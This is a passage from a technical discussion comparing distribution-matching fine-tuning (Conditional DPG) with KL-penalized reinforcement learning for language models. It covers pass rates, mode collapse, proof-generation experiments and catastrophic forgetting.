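| β | Base model passes 50% | Base model passes 10% | Base model passes 1% |
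|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 94% | 60% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

So a single β can lead to very different pass rates on easy and hard inputs. Dymetman makes the same point about strong and weak base models, and suggests choosing the desired pass rate first and calculating β from it. Conditional DPG has no such setting, because every output sampled from its target distribution passes, whatever the input.

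Korbak and colleagues see a remaining advantage for DPG because it can aim at any target, such as one in which half of all biographies are about women. The advantage is limited, because reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can aim at that target too. With a reward of 1 for each biography of a woman, a β of about 0.4 would produce it. But someone would have to work out that value first, and the reward alone isn't enough to calculate it.

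### What happens as the penalty shrinks

As β approaches zero, p_β approaches Conditional DPG's target, which is the base model with its failures removed. Dymetman proves this and shows that the forward KL from that target to p_β is exactly the negative logarithm of p_β's pass rate. For "two cats" at β = 0.2, this KL is only 0.06 nats.

Training cannot start at the limit, β = 0, because the penalty then disappears and every distribution over passing outputs gets the same reward. Training also cannot directly minimize the reverse KL to the filtered model, which is infinite for any model that gives a failing output even a tiny probability, as language models do. The forward KL stays finite, so DPG can train toward the filtered model from the start.

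If a model could match its target exactly, the direction of the divergence would make no difference to the best solution. Real models usually can't, and then it matters a great deal. Suppose two models differ in both pass rate and divergence from the base model. The gap between their penalized rewards is

(difference in pass rate) − β × (difference in divergence).

When β is very small, a slightly higher pass rate outweighs a large loss of variety. The easiest way to reach a high pass rate is often to repeat a few safe outputs, since a model can do this by learning one likely token for each position. But to reproduce the whole filtered distribution, it must learn the right probabilities wherever the text could continue in more than one way. Dymetman therefore expects a small β to push models towards a handful of passing outputs.

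In a toy example of the effect, each text consists of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a text passes if its first and last tokens match. The trained model generates the last token without access to the first, so it cannot reproduce the filtered distribution over the nine passing texts. It puts 97% of its probability on the three texts that repeat one token throughout when β = 0.2, and on a single text when β = 0.1.

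The best model of the same restricted type under the forward KL avoids this collapse, but it passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model's 35%. Neither this model nor the collapsed one would be much use to someone who wanted varied outputs that pass.

Dymetman presents the collapse as a qualitative prediction for real language models, not a guarantee. Limited capacity isn't the only possible cause, since in the toy example even a model that could represent the filtered distribution collapsed when training began with a very small β. Starting from a solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

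### A test on mathematical proofs

Kruszewski and colleagues tested the choice of divergence on the 7-billion-parameter Lean model. They started with 10,000 solvable problems and held out 200 for testing. All their own variants are trained to match the filtered base model, but a setting called α moves the divergence from the forward KL at 0 towards the reverse KL at 1.

Ignoring constants and the baseline, α changes each weight w = p_c/π to w^(1−α). This gives the following weights for the partly trained "two cats" model from earlier.

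| Output | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| deux chats | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 chats | 1.5 | 1.36 | 1.00 |
| les 2 chats | 6 | 3.83 | 1.00 |
| 2 2 2 | 2 | 1.68 | 1.00 |

Near α = 1, every passing output has almost the same weight, as in REINFORCE. Lower values of α put more weight on passing outputs that the model produces too rarely.

With α = 0.25, the model solved more of the test problems within 256 attempts than any other method in the comparison. With α at 0.995 or higher, it matched the reinforcement learning methods on the first attempt and typically still solved more problems than they did when given many attempts.

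The main reinforcement learning method was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each output's reward with the average for the same prompt. Without a KL penalty, GRPO greatly improved results on the first attempt, but the base model did better when both models had 16 attempts. On one problem, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical.

A strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) largely prevented this loss, but α = 0.25 still did better on both the first attempt and the 256-attempt measure. In the 2022 comparison, the KL-penalized method either barely changed the model or produced repetitive code, so the newer result is better evidence for the distribution-matching approach. However, it covers only one strong penalty setting, one base model and one kind of task, and with 200 test problems, each problem accounts for half a percentage point.

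The experiment supports the 2022 paper's target distribution more than its training algorithm. That algorithm corresponds to α = 0 with no cap on the weights, but training in the experiment needed a cap when α was 0.5 or below.

Variety is valuable in Lean because a computer can check 256 proofs and keep one that works. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, looked for a similar benefit in moral reasoning, where several answers to a dilemma can be defensible. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and graded the responses against criteria written by experts. They found no significant advantage for distribution matching, which they tested with one method, FlowRL. On practical dilemmas, the Qwen model scored 0.60 after training with FlowRL and 0.67 with DAPO, a reward-maximizing method. However, FlowRL beat GRPO and PPO in every comparison.

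Based on plots of six cases, Zhang and colleagues suggest that high-scoring moral answers resemble one another more than high-scoring mathematical solutions do. But the study provides little evidence about Conditional DPG. FlowRL minimizes a reverse KL, and Zhang and colleagues define its target from the reward alone, without a base model. Their scores also measure the quality of one response or the average of eight, so giving eight different good answers doesn't raise a model's score.

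### What the 2022 claim about forgetting covers

Losing variety on one task is different from losing the ability to do other tasks. A translation model that always answered "2 chats" would have stopped producing many other good translations, but it might still summarize news articles as well as before.

Korbak and colleagues (2022) describe catastrophic forgetting as a dramatic loss of capabilities "beyond the scope of the control objective". Translation quality lies outside the digit rule, so the BLEU scores are relevant evidence under this definition, as are the ROUGE scores, diversity measures and code statistics. But all of these were measured on the task each model was being trained for. The paper reports no tests on other tasks, although the researchers could have given news articles to the model that had learned the digit rule.

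The theory's target distribution specifies the right distribution of French translations for each English sentence but places no condition on summaries. Translation and summarization use the same parameters, so an update that improves one can damage the other.

### Divergence on one task and losses on others

There is some evidence that staying close to the base model on the new task protects other skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, common sense and programming. They compared GRPO, with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty, to supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate correct answers from another source.

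Reinforcement learning improved the new task with almost no loss on other benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning caused substantial losses. The gap was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with sharp drops on the others. A similar experiment with a robot-control model showed the same pattern.

The best predictor of these losses was KL(a, π), averaged over prompts from the new task. A curve fitted to this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. Calculating the divergence requires no data from the old tasks, which makes it useful during training.

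To test the idea more thoroughly, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small neural network in a toy setting. The network learned to label each picture of a handwritten digit with any digit that was odd or even to match, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct labels for a picture of a 4. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothes. Here R² was 0.96, compared with at most 0.58 for measures of how far the network's weights had moved.

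In the toy setting, Shenfeld and colleagues could also calculate the closest correct distribution for each image. They drew labels from it and trained a network on them with supervised fine-tuning. This network forgot less than the ones trained with reinforcement learning. How much a network forgot under supervised fine-tuning therefore depended on which correct answers it learned.

The best distribution in the toy experiment has exactly the form that Korbak and colleagues chose as their target in 2022, provided the formula in the appendix is corrected. As printed, the formula minimizes KL(a, q) over distributions q that give incorrect labels zero probability, but this divergence is infinite whenever the base model gives an incorrect label any probability. Either summing over only the correct labels or swapping the order to KL(q, a) fixes this. Both give the base model with incorrect labels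 removed and the rest rescaled, and a lemma in the same appendix proves the second case.

The 2022 paper reports KL(π, a), but the strongest predictor of forgetting was the reverse, KL(a, π), which would be infinite for a model that matched the 2022 target perfectly. In the toy setting, KL(π, a) predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93. But a small divergence in either direction on translations is only indirect evidence about summaries.

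### Reinforcement learning is not always forgetful

In the 2022 paper, REINFORCE ruined translations by adding digits to the end. But when Shenfeld and colleagues tried a REINFORCE method on the science questions in *RL's Razor*, with the same rewards of 1 and 0, it preserved other skills about as well as GRPO.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning trains on samples from the current model, so it mostly reinforces answers the model already gives. They support this with a proof that, under certain conditions, training converges to the passing distribution closest to the starting model. The proof treats each update as two steps, keeping the passing outputs and then fitting the model to them, and it assumes a class of models that neural networks do not generally belong to. The digit experiment shows that the tendency to stay close to the starting model can fail, perhaps partly because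 the digit scorer was easy to exploit and the base model rarely passed it.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, confirmed the main pattern on Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on an arithmetic game lowered the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's scores on other tasks by an average of 36.4 percentage points, while REINFORCE and GRPO caused no drop. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions.

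Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. The correlation between KL(a, π) and the loss on other tasks was 0.52, which gives an R² of about 0.27, compared with 0.71 in *RL's Razor*. Reinforcement learning had both the smallest divergences and the smallest losses, but between the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the model that had the larger divergence sometimes forgot less.

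Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT is especially relevant to Conditional DPG. It is rejection sampling fine-tuning with five answers to each prompt, so for any given prompt the model imitates samples from the same target distribution that Conditional DPG uses. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on general-knowledge questions lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 for GRPO. Choosing the correct distribution closest to the original model was therefore not enough to prevent forgetting.

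This seems to conflict with the toy experiment, where imitating that distribution worked best. The results may differ because Self-SFT reuses a small, fixed set of answers, which a model can overfit, and keeps more answers for easy prompts than for hard ones. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task.

Supervised fine-tuning matched or exceeded its earlier gains with little or no forgetting when Chen and colleagues had the current model write new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts. Conditional DPG also samples from the current model in every round, so it may be protected from forgetting in the same way.

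The benefit of fresh data may not extend to Conditional DPG, however, because it combines fresh samples with the forward KL. Chen and colleagues trace the benefit to the reverse KL, which reinforcement learning minimizes. In a simulation with one bell curve for old knowledge and another for the new task, training with the reverse KL left the old curve almost intact, while the forward KL reduced the model's overlap with it by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a simpler model that had only one curve, the forward KL led to slightly less forgetting than the reverse KL. None of these studies tested a model trained with both fresh samples and the forward KL on tasks outside that training.
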